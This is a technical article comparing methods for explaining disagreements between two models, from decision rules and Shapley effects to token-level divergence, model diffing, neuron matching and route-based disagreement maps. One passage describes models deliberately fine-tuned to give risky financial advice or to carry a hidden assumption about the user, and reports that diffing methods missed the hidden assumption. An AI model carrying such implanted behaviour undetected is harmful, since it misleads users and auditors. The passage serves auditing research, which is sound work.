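| Alteration | Minimum per leaf | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 example | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 61.5 |
| Noise | 1% of examples | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
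| Shuffling | 1 example | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 549.6 |
| Shuffling | 1% of examples | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 30.3 |
| Shift | 1 example | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 45.0 |
| Shift | 1% of examples | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 7.5 |

The rules work well for the shift, where the disagreements lie close together. In one version of the loan data, a single rule with two conditions captured every disagreement in all ten runs. With noise, recall on the same version was 0.12 at best, and no rules were found once each leaf had to hold 1% of the examples.

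Using the models' own training data could also bias the result. Random forests tend to fit their training examples closely, so A and B may agree more often on the earlier records, which both trained on, than on new ones.

### When the third model is inaccurate

The noise results show that an inaccurate third model can look like a good explanation. With a minimum of 1%, the user gets two short rules and an accuracy of 95%, but the rules miss three quarters of the disagreements, and the models agree on nearly half of the cases the rules cover. The accuracy is high only because disagreements are rare. When precision is close to one half, the tree makes about as many false flags as correct ones, so a tree that always predicted agreement would be about equally accurate.

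Allowing more rules doesn't necessarily help. After shuffling, a tree with no minimum produced about 550 rules, 18 times as many as with a minimum of 1%, and still found only half of the disagreements.

SHAP scores have the same weakness, because they sum to the discriminator's output, not to a measure of disagreement between A and B. The scores can be exact even when the discriminator has learned almost nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore show the discriminator's AUC beside its explanation. The AUC was above 0.99 in the Avazu comparison, but it depended on the meta-features, and averaged only 0.62 with a single one chosen at random. Five good meta-features were enough for an accurate discriminator and worked better than 28 poor ones.

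Even a perfectly accurate third model would show only associations. If two features are strongly correlated, a decision tree may split on one and never use the other, regardless of which one the two original models rely on. A meta-feature that neither model uses can also predict their disagreements very well. Such a feature is useful for choosing between the models on a new case, but it doesn't explain how they work.

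### Shapley effects of the difference function

Instead of training a model to predict disagreement, we can divide up the variance of the difference function d = f_A − f_B. Let X be an input drawn at random from the data. For a set S of features, define

v(S) = Var( E[ d(X) | X_S ] ),

where X_S stands for the values of the features in S. This is the explained variance, the part of the variation in the gap that we could predict from those features alone. It is zero for the empty set and Var(d) for the full set. The Shapley values of v are called Shapley effects.

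Owen proposed the measure for independent inputs in *Sobol' Indices and Shapley Value* (2014). *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2016) named it and analysed dependent inputs, and Owen and Prieur developed that analysis further in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016). All three papers study a single function, but it can be any function with finite variance, including d.

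Shapley effects are exact, like all Shapley values, and here they are also non-negative. By the law of total variance, learning feature i when we already know S changes the explained variance by

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = E[ Var( E[ d | X_S, Xᵢ ] | X_S ) ],

which is the average of a variance and can't be negative. The game is therefore monotone. The squared gap on a single input is not, which is why its shares could be negative.

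For the linear pair, d = 2x₁ − x₂. If the inputs are independent and have variance 1, then x₁ alone explains a variance of 4, x₂ alone explains 1, and the two together explain 5. The Shapley effects are

φ₁ = ½[(4 − 0) + (5 − 1)] = 4,
φ₂ = ½[(1 − 0) + (5 − 4)] = 1.

The diagonal of Bley and colleagues' pairwise matrix was also (4, 1), but on a single input it left out the interaction −4x₁x₂. Across the whole dataset, this interaction contributes −4 times the covariance of x₁ and x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are independent, their covariance is zero, so 4 and 1 add up exactly to the total.

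When features interact in d itself, Shapley effects split the variance of the interaction equally among them. If d = x₁x₂, with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, neither feature explains any variance alone, but together they explain a variance of 1, so each gets ½. Owen proved that for independent inputs, a feature's Shapley effect lies between two Sobol' indices, which are older measures and easier to compute. The lower index is the variance the feature explains alone, and the upper index is the variance left unexplained when we know every other feature. In this example they are 0 and 1.

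Variance leaves out any constant gap. If A's output is always 5 higher than B's, Var(d) is zero and every feature gets zero, although the models disagree on every input. The average squared gap is

E[d²] = Var(d) + (E[d])²,

and Shapley effects divide only the first term. Anyone who reports them should also report the average gap.

### Correlated features and cost

Correlation changes the shares considerably. Suppose the inputs of the linear pair are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The variance of d falls to 3, and the shares become 2.625 and 0.375. x₂ alone now explains none of the variance. When x₂ is higher, it lowers d directly, but x₁ also tends to be higher, which raises d by the same amount on average. x₂ still gets a positive share because it explains the variance that remains once we know x₁.

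A feature that neither model uses can also get credit. Owen and Prieur show that x₂ gets a ρ²/2 share of the variance when d = x₁ and x₂ has correlation ρ with x₁. If two credit models differ only in how they treat income, and a neighbourhood score has a correlation of 0.8 with income, the neighbourhood score gets 32% of the variance. This could be informative for an auditor worried about indirect discrimination, since the gap between the models does vary with neighbourhood, but it is misleading for a developer who wants to know which input the models treat differently.

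Owen and Prieur consider the credit reasonable. In their most extreme example, one feature is always exactly a million times the other, so any function of one can be written as a function of the other, and the two get equal shares. They also prefer Shapley effects to a competing method for dependent inputs, which can produce negative importances and is undefined for correlated normal variables.

As with Shapley values for one input, the computation required limits the method to a modest number of features. In *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis*, Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo developed algorithms that reduce the work for k features from about k!·k to 2ᵏ. For ten features, it falls from about 36 million to 1,024. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* offers an approximation by random sampling.

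We also need to estimate E[d | X_S] for many sets of features. With real data, this often means fitting a model of how the features vary together, so we may again rely on an inaccurate auxiliary model.

### Where two language models part

A language model produces its response one token at a time, which offers another way to locate disagreement. Give both models the same prompt x and the same response y, and at each position t compute

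KLₜ = KL( P_A(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ P_B(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ).

Both models must use the same tokens. One pass through each model gives a disagreement value for every position. A high value marks a place where the models would continue the same text differently.

*SAVeR²* (2026), a method for training reasoning models to be safer, averages these values over many responses to measure how far into a response the training has an effect. The divergence from the original model stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts and stayed low on general prompts.

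*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared 66 fine-tuned models with their base models and found a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte of text. The median was 0.95 for random pairs of models of the same type and 2.2 for pairs of different types. Small averages can hide large differences at a few positions. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) describes earlier research in which almost all of the divergence between base and chat models fell on discourse markers, polite phrases and safety disclaimers.

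KLₜ identifies a position in the output, but its value depends on the whole prompt and all of the response so far. Suppose two models summarise a long contract, and their summaries first differ where one writes "may" and the other writes "must". KLₜ is high at that word, but it doesn't show which clause of the contract caused the difference.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested whether the positions alone reveal anything interesting. Model diffing is the search for systematic differences between two models when nobody knows in advance what to look for. They compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a later preview, using prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. One version wrote the responses, and each position received the score

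KLₜ / (H_A + H_B),

where H_A and H_B are the entropies of the two models' next-token distributions. They approximated the KL divergence from the 20 most likely tokens. At the highest-scoring positions, which they call fork tokens, each version wrote 20 short continuations, and a language model looked for differences between the two sets.

The method found places where the versions diverge, but the differences were mostly in formatting or minor wording. At one fork token, all 20 continuations from the preview opened a formula with two dollar signs, while all 20 from the stable release used one. At another, the preview wrote headings where the stable release used bold text.

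The score probably contributed to this outcome. Kempf and colleagues divide the KL divergence by the models' entropies to avoid positions where both models are uncertain, but this also strongly favours positions where each model has a fixed habit. Suppose one model gives two formatting symbols probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the other gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The divergence is 4.50 and the score is 40. At another position, the models are choosing between three words, and give them probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The divergence there is 0.27 and the score is 0.13. The formatting position has 16 times the divergence but 300 times the score.

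### Describing differences between whole responses

Kempf and colleagues' main experiments compared two other methods, which work on complete responses. In the first, a language model reads both models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts and lists the differences. Software groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers".

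The alternative uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers also call them features, although they are not input features. A separate "reader" model processes the responses of both models, and the method selects the internal features that are active more often for one model's responses than for the other's. A language model then turns these features into hypotheses about how the two models differ.

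A judge model checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. The two methods were about equally accurate overall, but the purely language-based one described behaviour more abstractly. For example, its hypothesis was that the Gemini preview uses tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method's was that the preview uses more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's.

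Two further comparisons used models with a known difference. In the first, a Qwen model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected that it gave harmful advice, but only the language-based method detected that its average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. In the second, a Gemma model had been trained to assume that the user is a woman, and neither method detected this. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing the assumption, and even on those it appeared in fewer than 7% of responses, a rate not significantly different from the original model's. The outcome of such a search therefore depends heavily on the prompts. The accuracy figures also warrant some caution because the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the hypotheses and judged them.

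### From output tokens to prompt tokens

To find the part of a prompt behind a disagreement, we could remove one token at a time and measure how much the divergence changes. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out, for a single model, that every removal needs another pass through the model and that the procedure must be repeated for each new example. For two models and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, that is 2,000 extra passes.

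Several recent methods attribute one model's response to its prompt, and we can adapt them to pairs. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the response given the full prompt, divided by its probability without the information from that token. This score is linear in the log-probability. Subtracting B's score from A's therefore gives the effect of the token on

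ln( p_A(response) / p_B(response) ),

the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for the same response. Averaged over responses that A writes, this log-ratio equals the KL divergence between the models' distributions over whole responses.

Suppose a base model gives a refusal a probability of 0.04 without the word "poison" in the prompt and 0.05 with it, while a fine-tuned model gives it 0.02 and 0.08. The word's scores are ln 1.25 = 0.22 for the base model and ln 4 = 1.39 for the fine-tuned model. The difference is 1.16, which means the factor by which the word raises the refusal's probability is 3.2 times as large in the fine-tuned model. Like other removal scores, these need not sum to the total. *DeltaTrace* (2026) instead masks all the chosen prompt tokens at once and divides the resulting change in a fixed response's score among them. Running it on both models with the same response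 and mask would give two maps to subtract.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) comes closer to comparing models. It attributes a model's preference for a wrong token to the input tokens and tracks how these attributions change between training checkpoints and between models of different sizes. Masking about two of the highest-scoring input tokens was enough, on average, to stop the model from preferring the wrong token. This supports the attribution within one model. A similar test for two models would mask the tokens that best explain the gap between them and check whether the models then agree.

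### Comparing internal features

Researchers with access to both models' weights can compare the models' internal features directly. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a language model when further training enables it to process images. They took a sparse autoencoder for the original language model and continued training it on the activations of the image-capable version. They measured how far each feature had turned by the cosine of the angle between its directions before and after this continued training. They kept the features that were in the quarter that had turned most and also responded to images.

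From these they selected features that were active more often on a particular task, such as judging where objects are relative to each other. To test a feature, they removed its direction from the model's activations at every layer. For the features with the largest effects, accuracy on questions about spatial relations fell by an average of 10 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. Accuracy on general questions about images changed by at most 1.5 points. The average drops are probably larger than a typical feature would produce, because they cover only the eight or ten strongest features per model, each tested on the images that activated it most.

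Removing a direction tests whether the model actually uses it, which is stronger evidence than a correlation with disagreement. But the result concerns directions inside the network and a whole category of tasks. To connect it to pixels or words, one would still have to attribute each internal feature's activation to the input. The method also relies on one model being a further-trained version of the other, so that the same feature can be identified in both.

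## How the disagreement map compares with saliency and the other methods

The methods described so far divide different quantities among the input features, so their maps can differ even when every calculation is correct. The table compares the methods, where n is the number of input features. A saliency map is an attribution map over an image, and the plain gradient is the simplest kind.

| Method | What it divides | Exact | Negative shares | Baseline | Access | Cost | Same architecture |
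|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracted gradients | No fixed total | No | Yes | No | Gradients | 1 gradient per network | No |
| Subtracted integrated gradients | Gap between scores, minus the gap at the baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gradients | 20 to 300 gradients per network | No |
| Subtracted LRP maps | Gap between scores | Roughly, since biases absorb some relevance | Yes | No | Weights and activations | 1 backward pass per network | No |
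| Subtracted occlusion maps | Gap between scores | No | Yes | Yes | Outputs | n + 1 evaluations per network | No |
| Shapley values of an output divergence | Divergence, minus its value at the baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Outputs | 2ⁿ evaluations per network, or sampling | No |
| Diagonal of the pairwise matrix | Squared gap | No | No | Depends on the maps used | Depends on the maps used | 1 map per network | No |
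| Shapley effects | Variance of the gap over a dataset | Yes | No | No, but needs the data distribution | Outputs | Up to 2ⁿ subsets, once per dataset | No |
| Third model trained on disagreements | No fixed total | No | Depends on the explanation | No | Outputs | 1 training run per dataset | No |
| Disagreement map | Squared Hellinger distance between route distributions | Yes, counting the stop state | No | No | Weights and activations | 3 backward passes | Yes, with matching neurons |

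Only the disagreement map gives exact, non-negative shares for a single input, but it is also the only method that requires the two networks to have the same layout. It should also be fairly fast. On one GPU, *Playing the Network Backward* measured 0.02 seconds for a gradient of ViT-B/16, 0.10 seconds for a Routing Game attribution map and 6.71 seconds for KernelSHAP. The disagreement map's three passes would take about 0.3 seconds per image at the Routing Game's speed.

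### Five maps of one disagreement

The linear pair f_A = 3x₁ + x₂ and f_B = x₁ + 2x₂ is small enough to compare the methods directly. Each entry gives the scores of x₁ and x₂. The Routing Game row covers only the routes that reach the input.

| Method | Input (1, 1) | Input (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference map | (2, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Shapley values of the squared gap | (2, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Diagonal of the pairwise matrix | (4, 1) | (4, 4) |
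| Disagreement map, Routing Game | (0.042, 0.050) | (0.054, 0.034) |
| Disagreement map, Stopping Game | (0.042, 0.050) | (0.042, 0.050) |

At (1, 1), the first three methods give x₁ the larger score, but the disagreement map gives x₂ 55% of the total. The map compares proportions. A sends 75% of its routes to x₁ and B sends 33%, so each feature's probability changes by 42 percentage points. The Hellinger distance gives more weight to a change from a small probability, and the smallest probability here is A's 25% for x₂.

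If we multiply B's output by 10, the difference map at (1, 1) becomes (−7, −19), but the disagreement map stays the same. The difference map is therefore better when the size of each contribution matters, as it does for a credit score with a fixed threshold.

### Matching the neurons of separately trained networks

Swapping two hidden neurons, as in the earlier example, leaves a network's function unchanged but can give a squared distance of 0.2. A fine-tuned copy mostly avoids this problem because its neurons start in the same order as the original's. Separately trained networks have no shared order. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual random starting weights favour no particular order and that training treats every order alike. Each run therefore ends with its own order. The same is true of channels in convolutional networks and heads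 in transformers.

Before comparing such networks, we need to know which neurons correspond. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) describes activation matching, which runs both networks on the same data and pairs neurons whose activations vary together. This method can match each layer separately. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that we can instead match neurons by their weights, which requires no data.

Weight matching solves the swapped-neuron example. We score a pair of neurons by multiplying their corresponding incoming and outgoing weights and adding the products. A's h₁ scores 4·1 + 1·4 + 1·1 = 9 with B's h₁, and 4·4 + 1·1 + 1·1 = 18 with B's h₂. The best assignment pairs A's h₁ with B's h₂, and renumbering B's neurons to match reduces the squared distance to 0. Activation matching would fail on the input (1, 1) alone, because every hidden neuron equals 5 there. At (1, 0) the activations are 4 and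 1 in A but 1 and 4 in B, so this input identifies the correct pairs.

Deep networks are harder, because the best weight matching in one layer depends on the order of the neurons in neighboring layers. Finding the best order for all layers together is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known. A common shortcut solves one layer at a time while holding the others fixed. Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026), in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, warn that an early mistake can then spread to other layers. They report that most existing methods can undo a known shuffle of a network. But when the researchers tried to align separately trained networks that each stored a 3D scene, the correlations between neurons were ambiguous and noisy.

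Their own method works from the input to the output and gradually turns soft matches into firm ones. It reduced the loss barrier, which is the rise in error along the straight line between the two networks' weights. A low barrier is evidence that we can average the aligned networks, but some neurons may still have no counterpart.

It is an open question how many neurons in any particular pair of networks have a counterpart. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in models trained from different random seeds. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that early studies found only limited one-to-one matching, while later work found some neurons that recur. If most neurons in a pair have no counterpart, the route distance will be large even with the best possible matching.

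The lower bound from the arrival probabilities is a check because it does not depend on how the hidden neurons are matched. If the bound is high, the two networks' routes lead to different features. If it is low but the aligned route distance is high, the difference could come from the networks' internal calculations or from a poor matching.

If the comparison is planned before training, another option is to fix some weights at the same values in every run, which can give each neuron a consistent role. Bürgin and colleagues study such networks. The method can fail when a neuron that cannot receive one pixel directly recovers that pixel's value from neighbouring pixels, and so remains interchangeable with other neurons.

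### Rescaled neurons

Rescaling a hidden neuron also leaves the function unchanged but alters the Stopping Game's routes. In network A of the swapped-neuron example, suppose we double h₁ and halve its output weight. The probability of moving from the output to h₁ falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The overlap is

√(1/2 · 1/3) + √(1/2 · 2/3) = 0.986,

so the squared distance is 0.014, with 0.008 on x₁ and 0.006 on x₂. Larger factors have larger effects. With a factor of 100, the squared distance is 0.226, which is more than the distance caused by swapping the neurons.

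The Routing Game gives a distance of 0 in both cases if ε = 0. A positive ε takes a smaller fraction of larger contributions, so rescaling slightly changes the probability of stopping.

*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) removes the scale before matching neurons. It divides each neuron's incoming weights and bias by their Euclidean length and multiplies its outgoing weights by that length. Both versions of h₁ then have incoming weights of 0.970 and 0.243 and an outgoing weight of 4.12. The method matches neurons by which sample inputs activate them, and positive rescaling cannot change this.

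For the Stopping Game, dividing by the sum of the absolute incoming weights may be the better choice, because it removes the arbitrary scaling and restores the relative sizes that the route probabilities otherwise leave out. Doing this layer by layer from the input upwards makes that sum, the game's γ, equal to 1 for every hidden neuron. In a plain ReLU network, the probability of each route that reaches the input is then proportional to the absolute value of its contribution to the gradient. In the earlier network whose four routes contributed 14, −16, 5 and 10, the probabilities become 14/45, 16/45, 5/45 and 10/45.

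### Different outputs with identical routes

The disagreement map can also be zero everywhere even when the outputs differ. Suppose a classifier with no bias in its final layer gives two classes raw scores of 1 and 0. Multiplying all of that layer's weights by 10 changes the scores to 10 and 0. The probability of the first class rises from 0.73 to 0.99995, and the KL divergence between the original and new distributions is 2.1. The routes don't change, because both games divide by the total at each neuron and the factor of 10 cancels.

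Biases can have the same effect. In the earlier network with h₂ = max(−x₁ − 2x₂ + 33, 0), raising the constant from 33 to 35 lowers the output at (10, 10) from 56 to 46. All the neurons stay active and the weights don't change, so the Stopping Game's routes stay the same. The Routing Game's routes also stay the same here, because h₂ is the only option on the output's negative branch, whatever its size.

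A disagreement map can't replace an output divergence, because the outputs can change without a change in how the networks arrive at them, and vice versa. Reporting both shows which kind of change occurred.

### Maps of networks whose routes barely overlap

Each feature's share is the average of its two arrival probabilities minus the overlap g(s). The overlaps add up to 1 − H², so as H² approaches 1, every g(s) approaches 0 and the map approaches the average of the two arrival maps.

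Suppose both networks send 70% of their routes to x₁ and 30% to x₂, but through entirely different neurons. The disagreement map then gives x₁ a share of 0.7 and x₂ a share of 0.3 only because both networks reach x₁ more often, so it would look like an ordinary saliency map of either network. The conditioned distances of at least 0.99 on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are close to this case. At H = 0.99, H² is 0.98, so the map differs from the average arrival map by a total of only 0.02.

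Even when the routes overlap substantially, a feature's share cannot exceed its average arrival probability. A small watermark that 1% of each network's routes reach can account for at most 0.01 of the distance, however differently the networks treat it. One remedy is to divide each share by the feature's average arrival probability, which gives the fraction, from 0 to 1, of the traffic to that feature that the networks do not share. The features with 70% and 30% of the routes both get a value of 1, which correctly indicates that neither stands out. These ratios do not sum to H², so they are best shown beside the map.

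### The output neuron and the skip connections

A disagreement map covers only the routes from one output neuron. In the photograph example, A gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.6. This could happen if both networks calculate a "cat" score of ln 9 in the same way, while the "dog" score is 0 in A and ln 6 in B. The map for "cat" would then be zero everywhere, and only the map for "dog" could show the difference. When the networks predict different classes, we should make a map for each predicted class.

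In the formal definition, an output neuron with a score of zero or less stops every route immediately. Subtracting the same constant from all of B's class scores could therefore make the "cat" score negative and raise the squared distance to 1, even though B's probabilities wouldn't change. The published code probably doesn't work this way. If it did, the distances between random copies would have varied much more than they did, because about half of the scores in randomized networks should be negative. Other implementations should also let routes leave the output neuron whatever the sign of its score.

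The route distance also depends on the even split at skip connections, which is only a convention. Suppose a network has 16 blocks, each with a skip connection, and that routes skipping a block keep all their overlap while routes through it keep 80%. With an even split, each block preserves 90% of the overlap, and H² is 1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 0.81. If 90% of the routes skip each block, H² is 0.28. The networks are the same in both cases, so a finding that depends on the even split is weak. Repeating the calculation with a few other splits would show whether a finding depends on it.

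Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution map. A similar list for a disagreement map would include the game, the output neuron, the skip-connection split, the method of matching neurons, the share of the stop state, and whether the map covers only routes that reach the input.

### Where the disagreement map has an advantage

The disagreement map needs no baseline. The constant offset that inflated the Shapley shares of the squared gap does not affect the map, because the Stopping Game's moves depend only on the weights and the Routing Game's distance calculation leaves out biases.

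Disagreements about different features can't cancel each other either, and the shares stay finite when a neuron is active in only one network.

The randomized copies of ViT-B/16 suggest that the map can also show differences that do not appear in attribution maps. This sensitivity helps us check whether fine-tuning has changed how a network calculates its answer, but it also makes the map respond to swapped neurons. By design, the disagreement map lacks implementation invariance, which Schiller and colleagues list among the desirable properties of explanations.

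### How to test a disagreement map

One test is to plant a known difference. We could fine-tune a copy of a trained image classifier on photographs in which a small coloured square marks one class. The disagreement map should then concentrate on the square when it is present and be weaker on the same photographs without it. A second copy, fine-tuned for equally long on unmarked photographs, would show how much fine-tuning changes the routes even without the square.

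The average arrival map is an essential control because both networks might send many routes to a conspicuous square. A saturated disagreement map would then highlight the square even if it didn't contribute to the disagreement. To pass the test, the disagreement map should place a clearly larger fraction of its total on the square than the average arrival map does.

Planting differences of several sizes would make the test stronger. Schiller and colleagues use "conveyance" to mean whether a controlled increase in uncertainty appears in the attributions of the right features. For two networks, we could save the copy at several points during fine-tuning and check that the square's share rises as the copy relies more on the square.

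Editing the weights by hand gives a more precise target. If a single neuron has ten equal positive weights and we set one of them to zero in the copy, the squared distance in the Stopping Game is 1 − √0.9 = 0.051. The edited feature accounts for 0.050 of this, or 97%. The other nine features, whose probabilities rise from 1/10 to 1/9, share the rest. In a deep network, the edit would also change later activations, so we should expect the edited feature's share to be less than 97%. If a map did not rank that feature first, we would need to explain why.

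The removal test suggested earlier for output divergences also suits disagreement maps, and the pixel-flipping test in *Playing the Network Backward* could be adapted for it. That test replaces 1,568 of an image's 150,528 colour values at a time with the average colour, so replacing the whole image takes 96 steps. For two networks, we would record the output divergence and the route distance at every step. The map divides the route distance, so the route distance is the fairer test of the map itself. The output divergence is closer to what most users care about, but it can't fall if it is already zero.

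Features can also act together. Hemmat and Fatemi replace the two highest-scoring features jointly and recompute the difference map to see how much interactions affect it. The equivalent test for a disagreement map would be to delete two regions separately and then together. If the joint effect differs greatly from the sum of the separate effects, ranking the regions individually is misleading.

Hemmat and Fatemi also add a little noise to the input and measure how much their map changes. Disagreement maps need this check because they can change abruptly. Suppose the constant in h₂ is 30.01 in A and 29.99 in B. At (10, 10), h₂ is 0.01 in A and inactive in B. The outputs are 70.95 and 71, but the squared distance in the Stopping Game is 0.714, the same as when the constants were 33 and 29. A small change to the input could activate h₂ in both networks and reduce the distance to zero.

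All of these tests should include a subtracted attribution map, ranked by absolute score, and a random ranking of the features. If the subtracted map locates the planted square as well as the disagreement map does, there is little reason to require matching architectures and access to the weights. The comparison should include pairs of networks with similar outputs, where the disagreement map ought to have the greatest advantage, and a pair that computes the same function with reordered and rescaled neurons. The disagreement map for that last pair should be zero after matching and normalisation.

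### Choosing a method

A difference map made with integrated gradients or Shapley values is usually the best start for a bank that has retrained its credit model. It shows which features raised or lowered an applicant's score under the new model, and it works even if the bank has switched to a different type of model. Shapley values of the JS divergence directly address why the two probability distributions differ, provided the models nearly agree at the baseline. An auditor who can only submit inputs and read the outputs can use either kind of Shapley value, or occlusion.

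Decision rules are easier to act on than thousands of individual maps when the bank is looking for patterns across many applicants. Shapley effects are better when the bank wants to divide the total variance of the gap among the features and has few enough features to compute them.

The disagreement map is best suited to comparing a network with a lightly edited or fine-tuned copy, especially when their outputs barely differ and a developer wants to know whether the calculation has changed. The Routing Game is the safer default because rescaling does not affect it. On VGG-16, however, it reached its maximum even for two photographs of the same class, so the Stopping Game may be more informative there. The full map isn't available for a small network distilled from a large one, but one can still compare the two networks' arrival probabilities or subtract one attribution map from the other.
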